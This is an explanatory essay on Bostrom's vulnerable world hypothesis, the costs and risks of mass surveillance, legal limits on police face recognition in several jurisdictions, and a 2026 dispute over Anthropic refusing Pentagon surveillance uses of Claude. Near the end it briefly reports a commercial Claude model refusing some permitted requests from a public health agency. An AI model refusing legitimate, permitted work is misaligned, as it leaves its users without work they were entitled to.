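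Bostrom's main example is the atomic bomb. When the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, nobody knew how hard a bomb would be to make. It turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a piece of metal and some glass had been enough. Governments could have closed every physics department, but someone would have leaked or rediscovered the secret. They could have confiscated glass and batteries, but people would have hidden some. Sooner or later individuals would have destroyed many cities, out of hatred, for ransom or out of curiosity.

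The hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to prevent nearly all serious crimes.
- No institution can reliably make countries cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
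- People and states have very varied motives. Many are self-interested, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population (about 1.2 billion of today's 8.2 billion people) or the loss of more than half of the world's economic output for over a decade. This would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors recovered. He deliberately set the threshold below existential catastrophe because he thinks even people who distrust government surveillance would accept much more of it to prevent the destruction of whole regions. He considers the hypothesis an open question but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

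| Type | How devastation happens | Bostrom's example | What watching individuals could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs from common materials | Catch attackers while they prepare |
| 2a | Powerful states have strong reasons to use destructive force | A nuclear first strike that leaves the enemy unable to retaliate | Little, and it might make war more likely |
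| 2b | A great many people each do slight damage | A climate far more sensitive to emissions | Often unnecessary, since governments can punish polluters afterwards |
| 0 | Nobody intends harm, but a technology has a hidden danger | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Very little, since there is no plot to find |

The case for watching everyone therefore rests mostly on Type 1.

### Why deterrence would not be enough

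Bostrom considers it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass murder even if they were sure to be caught. One in a million is 8,200 people worldwide. If police stopped 99% of them, they would miss 82, each of whom might destroy a city. Police would have to stop 99.99% to expect fewer than one attack to succeed, and they could hardly do that without knowing what everyone was preparing.

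Bostrom suggests that halving the number of would-be attackers would reduce the Type 1 risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how destructive the new weapon would be. Suppose there are 1,000 attackers, and the number needed to devastate civilisation is equally likely to be between 1 and 10, 10 and 100, or 100 and 1,000. Reducing the attackers to 500 helps only if it takes more than 500, and the chance of that is log 2 / log 1,000, or about 10%. With a million attackers and a correspondingly wider range, the chance is about 5%.

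### The high-tech panopticon

Bostrom illustrates very intensive surveillance with a hypothetical "high-tech panopticon", named after an eighteenth-century prison design in which one guard could see into every cell.

In Bostrom's scenario, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software classifies what the wearer's hands are doing and which objects are nearby. If something looks suspicious, the software sends the recording to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can ask the wearer to explain, or send a drone or the police. People may take off the tag only where other sensors can see them, which includes most buildings and vehicles. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until investigators need them, while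 other people and AI systems monitor the officers. Bostrom deliberately chose Orwellian names to remind readers how governments could use such a system.

He calculates that if the price fell to about $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone in the world would cost less than 1% of world economic output. For 8.2 billion people, the total would be about $1.15 trillion a year, although he thinks the savings from reduced crime could be larger. He doesn't estimate how many officers would be needed. If the software flagged each wearer once a month and an officer spent five minutes on each alert, the work would take 8.2 billion hours a year. That would require about 4.6 million officers working 1,800 hours each, or one for every 1,800 people, a far smaller share of the population than worked for the Stasi.

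Bostrom himself warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone. People who thought everything was on record might stop saying anything provocative, and a world government that fell to a harmful ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He also doubts that governments could wait for a black ball to appear before building a surveillance system, because building it would take years and the warning might last only days. They could build it in advance and leave most of its powers unused, but he acknowledges that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", which a later ruler could switch on.

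Futurism's *Big Brother*, a report on a talk Bostrom gave about the paper, says he argued that mass government surveillance "will be necessary" to save humanity. His conclusion in the paper is weaker. He calls the hypothesis a *pro tanto* reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, meaning one that other reasons can outweigh, and he does not judge whether these measures would be desirable overall. The misreading is understandable because the policy summary at the top of the paper says that a general defence against Type 1 inventions "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance".

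### Objections and replies

Very few people want to destroy civilisation, and those who do may not be competent. Nobody has done it yet, so it may be harder than it looks, or existing police work may be more effective than it looks. But Bostrom's argument is about weapons that are much easier to use than today's. He points out that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them. If one release of a virus could kill billions, one such group would be enough. The lack of catastrophic attacks so far is good evidence that the present risk is low, but weak evidence that it would stay low if such weapons became easier to use.

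Vaccines, masks and air filters might also make a new pathogen survivable without surveillance. A defender of the hypothesis can reply that a weapon these measures could stop would not be a black ball. That is true by definition, but it leaves open the likelihood of a weapon that is cheap to make and has no affordable defence.

Surveillance might miss the most capable attackers. A government won't use its own surveillance to stop itself from using a terrible weapon, and Bostrom thinks tighter control at home could make wars between states worse. Insiders are also hard to catch. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. He died before he could stand trial. A camera worn around the neck of someone whose job involves handling anthrax would record little that looked unusual.

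Bostrom proposes global governance strong enough to restrain states and to make every country watch its own people, because one country that refused could shelter an attacker. But Caplan thought a single world government would make lasting totalitarianism far more likely.

Somebody could also capture the system. If it blocked every other route to mass harm, malicious people would have a strong reason to join the agency that ran it. Bostrom suggests requiring the consent of several independent bodies before the system can operate. He admits that people could subvert a well-meant project while building it, that design faults might appear only after a period of normal use, and that other governments might copy it without the safeguards.

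Oppression might even create new attackers. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant share of the people who would destroy civilisation. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A novel is weak evidence about real terrorists, though the mechanism is plausible. By Bostrom's reasoning, however, the effect on risk should be modest. If halving the number of such people lowers the risk by only 5% or 10%, doubling it should raise the risk by a similar amount.

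The surveillance system could lead to permanent tyranny, which many people fear as much as any weapon. Bostrom replies that building a system carefully in calm times might prevent a frightened government from building a worse one in a crisis. This reply works only if governments would probably build such a system anyway. He adds that even a net increase in the risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting. Whether it is depends on how that increase compares with the reduction in the risk of catastrophe.

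### Comparing the two risks

Nobody has reliable probabilities for either danger, but a simple calculation shows which assumptions decide the matter. Let *p* be the chance this century of the kind of catastrophe that surveillance is meant to prevent, and *e* the share of that risk it would remove. Let *q* be the chance of permanent tyranny that it would add, and *k* the number of times worse the tyranny would be than the catastrophe. If nothing else mattered, the system would do more good than harm when

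*p* × *e* > *q* × *k*.

All the figures in this table are invented:

| *p* | *e* | *q* | *k* | *p* × *e* | *q* × *k* | Better with the system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 1% | 1 | 5% | 1% | Yes |
| 10% | 50% | 1% | 10 | 5% | 10% | No |
| 1% | 50% | 1% | 1 | 0.5% | 1% | No |
| 10% | 5% | 1% | 1 | 0.5% | 1% | No |
| 10% | 50% | 0.1% | 10 | 5% | 1% | Yes |

The value of *k* depends on the catastrophe. For extinction, *k* might be close to 1, since either outcome would destroy most of humanity's future. For a disaster that kills 15% of humanity but allows the rest to recover, someone who cares about later generations could put *k* far above 10. An argument for surveillance that combines the probability of the lesser disaster with the badness of extinction greatly overstates the benefit.

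In the fourth row, the system removes only a twentieth of the risk, perhaps because a large country refuses to take part or because the most likely attackers are states. In the last row, safeguards make tyranny ten times less likely than in the second row, which is enough to reverse the conclusion.

The risk of tyranny also lasts as long as the surveillance system does, because every new government inherits the system. If there were a 0.1% chance each year that a government would use it to take permanent control, the chance over a century would be about 9.5%. The danger from a particular weapon might end much sooner, for instance if someone developed a defence against it.

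The formula leaves out everyday harms, such as wrongful arrests and self-censorship, and everyday benefits, such as less crime. It also compares the system with doing nothing. If controls on laboratories had already removed 60% of a 10% risk, surveillance could reduce only the remaining 4%, and its benefit in the first row would fall from 5% to 2%.

### Controlling materials

Bostrom thinks it might be prudent to start with partial measures. In biotechnology, governments could screen the staff of certain laboratories, track dangerous materials and require suppliers to check their customers. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, instead of anyone being able to buy a machine and make it at home. Governments could also spend more on defences such as outbreak monitoring and air filters.

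These controls apply to people who do certain work or buy certain equipment, so most people's lives would stay private. They would also be of little use to a dictator, since a list of people who order DNA does not show who is organising a strike.

Narrow controls cover only the dangers somebody has thought of. If a weapon needed nothing rarer than glass and batteries, controlling purchases would be no use. Attackers can also go to a country with laxer rules. Ćirković wants researchers to map possible technologies in advance, including how each depends on others, so that governments know where the dangerous ones are. Such a map would make narrow controls more useful, but it could also guide an attacker. Bostrom warns that risk assessment can itself produce dangerous information.

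### Answering one question without revealing the rest

A bomb-sniffing dog can show that a bag is safe without revealing what else is in it. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, use this example to illustrate "structured transparency". A system has this property to the extent that it enforces rules about who may know what, when, and what they may do with it. The approach builds on Helen Nissenbaum's argument that people care more about whether information flows appropriately than about keeping it secret.

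Suppose DNA suppliers want to know whether a customer has split an order for a dangerous virus among several of them. The five components that Trask and colleagues describe would then work as follows:

- **Input privacy:** the software compares the orders without showing any supplier the others' customers.
- **Output privacy:** nobody can work out from the answer what else a customer ordered.
- **Input verification:** the suppliers can confirm that the orders are genuine.
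- **Output verification:** an auditor can confirm that the software ran the agreed test.
- **Flow governance:** nobody can change the test without the consent of everyone the rules name.

Trask and colleagues also describe three obstacles. People who receive information can copy it and use it for something else. Useful facts often come bundled with others. For example, a video that places a suspect in a street also shows everyone else there. An overseer who checks for misuse learns even more than the people being checked, so someone has to watch the overseer. Encryption can help with the last two obstacles because some methods let computers process data that nobody can read. No technique fully solves the copying problem.

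These methods can be slow. Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data, needs a lot of computing power even for simple tasks. Secure multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate a result without showing one another their data, needs less computing power but requires the parties to exchange many more messages. *Syft 0.5* (2021) presents an early software platform for these methods, and *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) considers using them to oversee AI. Neither paper shows that these methods could handle live video from billions of people.

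Police could use the same methods to find a phone that was near three crime scenes. If the mast near each scene logged 10,000 of a city's million phones, and people moved about independently, about one innocent person's phone would appear on all three lists by chance. The police would learn that person's phone number and the culprit's, instead of nearly 30,000 numbers. But they could just as easily search for phones that had been at three demonstrations.

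Trask and colleagues deliberately leave open which flows of information are right, since communities with different values will disagree. Bostrom thinks structured transparency could make even the panopticon somewhat resistant to abuse, but he does not estimate how likely this is to work. The protection depends on who can change what the system looks for. If one president appoints everyone whose consent the system needs, a software update could make a tag that detects bomb-making start reporting prayer meetings, even though all the encryption still works.

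## Checking the legal limits on biometric surveillance

In some countries a statute settles who can change what a surveillance system looks for. In others, the police settle it themselves, in a policy they can rewrite. Five questions help to show how far a country's rules restrain the people who run the cameras:

1. Does the law ban the use, permit it by statute or merely not forbid it? If no law forbids it, the police can start using it, and later expand it, without asking anyone.
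2. Who authorises each use? A senior officer has more reason to say yes than a judge does.
3. May the police search footage later? A ban on live scanning does not stop them from searching last week's recordings.
4. Who audits the searches, and does the auditing actually happen?
5. What can someone do after a wrong match? A right to complain is little use to people who never learn that software led the police to them.

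The answers for police use of face recognition at the start of December 2026 were roughly these:

| | EU | England and Wales | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live scanning | Ban with three exceptions | No specific statute | No general federal statute; some state and city limits | Permitted for public security |
| Who authorises it | A judge or independent authority | Senior police officers | Depends on the state or agency | The authorities themselves |
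| Later searches | Permitted, with looser rules | Permitted | Mostly permitted | Permitted |
| Who audits | Data protection and market regulators | Several overlapping bodies | Varies widely | Bodies within the state |
| Remedy for a wrong match | Complaint or lawsuit | Complaint or lawsuit | Usually a lawsuit | Mainly a complaint to the state |

### The EU's ban and its exceptions

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned police from using "real-time" remote biometric identification, which includes live face recognition, in publicly accessible places. Real time includes short delays, so police cannot avoid the ban by waiting a few minutes, but the Act does not define how long a delay can be before a search stops counting as real-time.

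Police may still search for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, a law firm's copy of the text, gives the other two exceptions. One covers an imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. The other covers people suspected of any of 16 listed types of crime, including murder, rape and drug trafficking, if the crime carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned.

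A country must pass its own law before its police can use any of these exceptions. According to *Prohibited AI Practices*, an online guide to the Act, the police must also assess the effect on fundamental rights and get permission from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start without permission and apply for it within 24 hours, but if permission is refused, they must stop and delete the results.

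Article 5 also bans building face recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet or security cameras. It bans using biometric data to infer someone's race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation, with an exception for some police sorting of biometric data. A "Uyghur alert" that flagged passers-by for their ethnicity would probably violate this second ban.

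A scraping ban can be slow to enforce against a foreign company, as Britain has found under its data protection law. In 2022 the Information Commissioner's Office fined the American company Clearview AI £7.5 million for collecting images of British residents' faces and ordered it to delete them. According to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, the company was still contesting this in the Court of Appeal in October 2026, arguing that the regulator had no jurisdiction.

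The Act is much more lenient about searches of recorded footage. Police looking for a suspect must ask a court or an administrative authority for permission within 48 hours, and the Act does not require the authority to be independent. They need no permission to first identify a possible suspect from facts directly linked to a crime. This exemption covers the most common reason for a search, which is to identify an unknown face on a recording. The Act does forbid searches that have no link to a crime, the threat of a crime or a missing person.

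Even these rules do not apply yet, because they are among the Act's duties for "high-risk" systems. A regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for police systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the delay covers biometrics. Systems already on the market have longer to comply, and the Act as passed gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring older ones into line. Until the rules apply, later searches depend on national law and on an EU directive that allows police to process biometric data only when strictly necessary.

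### Britain's police policies and a promised statute

No British statute deals specifically with police face recognition. London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) relies on its own policy and on a "patchwork" of common law powers and data protection rules, according to Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion*. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had used live face recognition unlawfully because officers had too much discretion over whom to look for and where. The Met adopted its current policy in September 2024.

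Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged that policy in the High Court. Officers had stopped Thompson near London Bridge, and the court's *Press Summary* (2026) states that the software had matched him with a picture of his brother. The court rejected their claim on 21 April 2026. The policy allows live cameras only at crime or missing-person hotspots, in protective security operations, or where intelligence suggests that a wanted person will appear. Senior officers must approve each deployment and consider whether it might deter lawful protest. The system immediately deletes the biometric data of people who do not match.

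The court ruled mainly on whether the policy's rules were clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions, because the claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or that it breached the police's equality duty. Page (2026) stresses how many questions this narrow challenge left unanswered in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*. The Met can rewrite the policy without a vote in Parliament, provided it stays within the limits the courts have set. When the court ruled, Starkey (2026) reported in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* that an appeal would follow.

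The UK government consulted the public on a new law governing police use of biometrics and facial recognition from 4 December 2025 to 12 February 2026. The Home Office published the outcome on 4 November in *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026). Ministers plan a statute, a code of practice for the police and another for private companies. A single new watchdog would replace several existing ones. If a force broke the rules, the watchdog could ask a court for an injunction to stop that force using the technology, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

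These are still plans. The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who oversees police biometrics, welcomed them on 17 November in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but he was still waiting for the government to bring the Police Reform Bill before Parliament. He asked how the law would define necessity and proportionality, which safeguards would be in the statute rather than the code, and whether the watchdog would have enough money. The choice between statute and code matters because ministers can usually change a code more easily.

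Campaigners disagree about whether Parliament should copy the EU model. Liberty's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* favours an EU-style ban, with exceptions only for serious needs and with independent authorisation. Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* warns against that model because police can get round its vague safeguards. Both have a point, because the EU model would probably rule out the Met's ordinary hotspot deployments, with their broad watchlists, but would restrict searches of recordings much less.

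Police have expanded their use of live facial recognition without waiting for the statute. In a pilot in Croydon, south London, the Metropolitan Police mounted the cameras on street furniture instead of vans. More than 470,000 people walked past, and the Met reported one false alert and over 170 arrests. The Home Office credits the pilot with a 10.5% fall in local crime, but that figure compares Croydon only with the year before, not with similar places that had no cameras. The Met planned to put the cameras in the West End by the end of 2026.

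It is also testing handheld face scanning with 100 officers. Campaigners at Big Brother Watch found that Black and Asian people accounted for almost a quarter of such scans in South Wales but only 7% of the population. Per head, police scanned them about four times as often as everyone else. The figure doesn't explain why officers chose them, but it shows why a law needs to cover the decision to scan as well as the accuracy of the software.

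Audits are weakest for later searches. Each force has to audit at least 1% of its records. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* gives the results for England and Wales that the police inspectorate cited in November 2026:

| What the force did | Forces |
|---|---|
| Audited more than the required 1% | 10 |
| Audited the correct number | 2 |
| Had an auditor who could not access the national database | 2 |
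| Had not appointed an auditor | 7 |
| Sent no return, or an incomplete one | 22 |

Only 12 of the 43 forces showed that they had followed the rule. Inspectors also found photographs in the database that police should have deleted, although the High Court had ruled in 2012 that the Metropolitan Police was unlawfully keeping pictures of people who had never been convicted. Some investigators did not know that a match is only a lead and cannot serve as evidence.

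Someone wrongly arrested by the police can complain, go to a regulator or sue. In a response to the consultation, Gikay (2026) proposes one place for all complaints and redress, and independent authorisation for the more sensitive deployments.

### American law and the data it lets agencies buy

The United States has no general federal statute on face recognition. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, counted 15 states with limits on police use at the end of 2024. Washington state generally requires a warrant for live identification. San Francisco banned face recognition by city agencies in 2019. Illinois lets people sue companies that collect their biometric data without consent, but the law exempts state and local government. State limits do not generally bind federal agents, such as those who use Mobile Fortify. A person's protection therefore depends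 on where an officer scans them and which agency employs the officer.

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that the Constitution generally requires police to have a warrant to get a week or more of someone's location records from a phone company. But many apps also collect location data and pass it to advertisers and data brokers, who sell it. Federal agencies have bought such data without a warrant, arguing that *Carpenter* applies when the government compels a company to hand over data but not when it buys the data. In a 2021 memo, the Defense Intelligence Agency took this view and disclosed that its analysts had searched purchased location records of phones in the United States five times in two and a half years.

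Brokers usually leave out names, but this offers little protection. *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), by Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues, found that four approximate places and times were enough to single out 95% of the 1.5 million people whose phone records it examined. An agency that knows where someone lives and works already has two of those four points. In April 2024 the House of Representatives voted 219 to 199 to require a warrant before agencies buy such data, but the Senate did not pass the bill. According to Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*, more than two dozen groups again called for an end to the purchases in November 2026, noting that AI makes the data cheaper to analyse.

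Foreign intelligence has its own law, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Section 702 lets agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. Agencies also collect the messages Americans send to those foreigners, and can search for those messages later.

The Section 702 surveillance authority expired in June 2026, after the House failed to pass even a short extension (Roll Call, *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse*, 2026). Surveillance continued because existing court orders allow it until 17 March 2027. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that the director of national intelligence told Congress in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection. Some legislators wanted to attach a renewal to a larger bill before the new Congress met in January. Opponents objected that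 this would prevent a separate vote on requiring warrants. An assessor should check when collection has to stop, which can be many months after a law expires.

### China's rules for everyone but the state

China's internet regulator and Ministry of Public Security jointly issued the *Measures for the Security Management of the Application of Facial Recognition Technology*, which came into force on 1 June 2025. An organisation must have a specific purpose and a real need before it uses the technology, and it must assess the risks. It cannot make facial recognition the only way to prove identity if another method would do, or put facial recognition cameras in places like hotel rooms and changing rooms. An organisation that stores facial data on 100,000 people or more must register with the authorities.

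These rules restrict shops, hotels and housing estates, and Chinese citizens have sometimes won cases against such businesses. Guo Bing, a law lecturer, sued a Hangzhou wildlife park that had replaced fingerprint entry with face scans. In 2021 a court ordered the park to delete his data.

The Measures require consent only where consent is the legal basis for using the data, and they allow secrecy where other laws provide for it. Under the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, the police and other state bodies do not need consent to use personal data for their legal duties, and they need not tell people about that use if doing so would obstruct those duties. Cameras in public places must be necessary for public security and have signs, but no independent judge decides whether a camera is necessary. If a state body breaks the law, its superiors or the data protection authorities order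 it to correct the mistake.

The Measures also exempt research and the training of algorithms. They may protect a Chinese resident from a landlord but leave that resident as exposed as before to the kind of police surveillance that led to detentions in Xinjiang. Stronger consumer privacy law is therefore weak evidence that a government has limited its own surveillance.

### How limits fail

Governments can widen an exception by redefining the offence. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament changed the law to allow a ban on the Budapest Pride march, and let police use face recognition to identify people at banned assemblies, even peaceful ones. It also extended the technology to all petty offences, including those punishable only by a fine. Lawyers argued that this broke the AI Act, although Hungarian police send still pictures to a state institute for matching, which might count as a later search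 rather than a live one. A huge crowd still marched in June 2025, and the police decided not to fine those who took part.

In Britain, police have expanded their use of facial recognition without any new law. According to GB News, they introduced retrospective searches to catch serious and violent offenders but came to use them mostly for minor cases. Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* mentions mail theft and antisocial behaviour, along with 16 investigations in Essex that involved no crime. Some of the 16 may have looked like crimes at first, so they do not prove misuse. But once the database and software exist, another search takes almost no effort, and officers have little reason to reserve the tool for serious crimes. Computer Weekly reports that live watchlists have also included people wanted for shoplifting and traffic offences.

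Private camera operators can carry out surveillance that the law forbids the police to carry out. New Orleans allowed its police to use face recognition only to search for particular suspects in serious crimes. In May 2025 The Washington Post revealed that a private organisation, Project NOLA, had been scanning the streets with more than 200 cameras and sending live alerts to officers' phones for two years. The alerts contributed to dozens of arrests. The police suspended the alerts shortly before the story appeared.

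The University of Birmingham's *Two Cameras, Two Rules* points out that British shops run live face recognition under different legal rules from the police, so the rules that apply to a shopper may change within a few steps. The government's promised code for businesses could narrow this gap. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of technology, wants the code to be compulsory, according to Biometric Update's *Ada Lovelace Institute wants UK to make retail facial recognition code mandatory*.

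Ordinary surveillance rules usually do not cover national security. The AI Act does not apply to systems used only for national security, defence or the military, whoever operates them. In the United States, the coalition opposing the renewal of Section 702 says officials have abused it to search for the messages of protesters, journalists and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Officials would not have needed a warrant or the donors' consent for those searches.

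The FBI's director, Kash Patel, has replied that more than 99% of the bureau's searches for Americans' messages now follow the rules. But Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, an opinion piece, cites press reports of a secret court ruling about filtering tools that staff could use to pick out an American's messages without logging a search. If those reports are right, the 99% figure covers only logged searches. Mother Jones' *Top intelligence Democrat says GOP should renew spy program* (2026) adds that in 2025 the FBI closed an office that monitored such abuses.

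Local voters can sometimes get a surveillance system removed. In October 2026 the head of Ulster County, New York, barred county agencies from using cameras made by Flock, which runs a network of number-plate readers, according to Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026). The same newsletter links to a 404 Media report that an intelligence-sharing centre in Orange County had told police to watch for suspicious behaviour by Flock's opponents at council meetings. Treating opponents as potential suspects could discourage future campaigns.

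### Sales abroad and what export controls reach

Steven Feldstein's *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019), published by the Carnegie Endowment, found AI surveillance in at least 75 of 176 countries. Chinese companies were the most widespread suppliers, providing it to 63 countries, while American companies supplied 32. The figures are old, include lawful uses, and don't show how many cameras each country has.

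*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023) found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import face recognition from China, especially in years of unrest. It found no such bias in American sales. This pattern fits *AI-tocracy*, by the same economists, which found that police in China buy more face recognition after protests, but it does not prove that the imports made governments more repressive.

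Western companies have also sold to police in China. Amnesty International's *Out of Control* (2020) reported that the French company Morpho, now part of Idemia, won a 2015 contract to supply face recognition to the Shanghai police. One surveillance system can have several foreign suppliers. Amnesty's *Shadows of Control* (2025) traced Pakistan's internet monitoring and filtering to the Chinese company Geedge Networks, with parts from American and French companies, and the country's phone interception to a German supplier.

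Export controls cover only some of this trade. In October 2019 the United States put 28 Chinese organisations on its Entity List because of their role in Xinjiang. They included the camera maker Hikvision, the face recognition companies SenseTime and Megvii, and 20 police and government bodies. Anyone sending them American goods or technology subject to the rules now needs a licence. This can make it harder for a listed company to get parts, but does not stop it selling finished cameras to Kenya or Serbia.

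EU rules from 2021 regulate exports of "cyber-surveillance" goods, meaning those designed to watch people covertly by extracting or analysing data from information and telecommunications systems. The exporter needs a licence even for a product that is not on the control list once the authorities have warned that a buyer may use it for internal repression. The European Commission explained in 2024 that facial recognition software for stored video could fall under these rules, while ordinary cameras that film public places do not. A police force can therefore buy the cameras freely and get the software from a supplier in another country.

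The AI Act does not close this gap, because Article 5 covers only what companies sell and people use within the EU. A European company can still develop a live face recognition system that EU police are almost never allowed to use, and export it to a government that scans every demonstration, unless another law stops the sale.

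## Judging whether AI companies can refuse to take part

An AI company can refuse a sale that the law allows. In 2026 the American company Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) use its language model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans. The department stopped buying from Anthropic and labelled it a risk to national security. Two courts have since ruled in opposite ways on whether the department could do that.

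### How the dispute unfolded

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement with the defence department worth up to $200 million. The terms allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

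In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary in charge of the department, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. At a meeting with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but gave it three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

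Amodei (2026) refused on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was a danger and the other that it was essential.

The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies that depended on it up to six months to do so. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain label and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the department.

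The formal decisions followed on 3 March, under two different statutes, but the talks continued. On 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had just described Anthropic as an unacceptable threat, emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They never signed it, and Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

The department gave its units 180 days to remove Claude, and in the meantime used it to support operations in the war with Iran. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that the label still applied and that the department was not using Claude for "war activities", according to *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Freedom Bunker's repost of an account of the interview.

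### What each side was defending

Amodei notes that the government can lawfully buy data about Americans without a warrant, such as records of their movements, web browsing and associations. Each record reveals little, but AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life, "automatically and at massive scale". He thinks such surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI.

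Legislators might have overlooked the compiling of files on every resident because no agency had enough staff to do it. If an analyst needed one hour to assemble a file on one person, files on 340 million residents would take about 190,000 analysts a full year. Under an "any lawful use" clause, an agency could give the job to software as soon as it could afford to, without asking Congress or Anthropic.

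The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The department objected to a supplier having any say at all. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither voters nor soldiers chose Anthropic's executives. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025 these executives had told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the restrictions, an arrangement no commander would want to depend on.

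The department also argued that built-in restrictions make a product unreliable. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency. Anthropic fixed the problem, but a similar refusal during a military operation could get people killed.

The argument from democracy is strongest where elected politicians have considered a use and allowed it. It is weaker for data the government buys, because the bill to require a warrant stalled in the Senate and Congress has not finished deciding. Anthropic accepted that the department could choose another supplier, and Amodei offered to help with the switch. The court cases were about whether the government could also punish the company for refusing.

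### Why two courts disagreed

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, examined a different statute and ruled two to one for the department.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
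| Court | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

Lin read section 3252 as a law against covert attacks. On that reading, a company that openly insists on its contract terms is not an adversary planning sabotage, even if its customer finds it arrogant. The department first claimed that Anthropic might switch Claude off or alter it during an operation. It dropped this claim after Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot reach a model the department has installed. The department then relied on the risk that Anthropic might tamper with a future version, but Lin noted that many other software suppliers could do the same.

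She also found that officials had skipped required steps. The department's rules require its intelligence under secretary to assess the risk, but Michael wrote the assessment instead, while he was negotiating the contract. Nobody explained why milder measures would not work. The department conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to forbid its contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

In the D.C. Circuit, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that section 4713 does not require a bad motive. The judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But in their view, training Claude to decline certain tasks counts as manipulating what the product does. They thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system built on Claude might "fail to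 engage", MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports.

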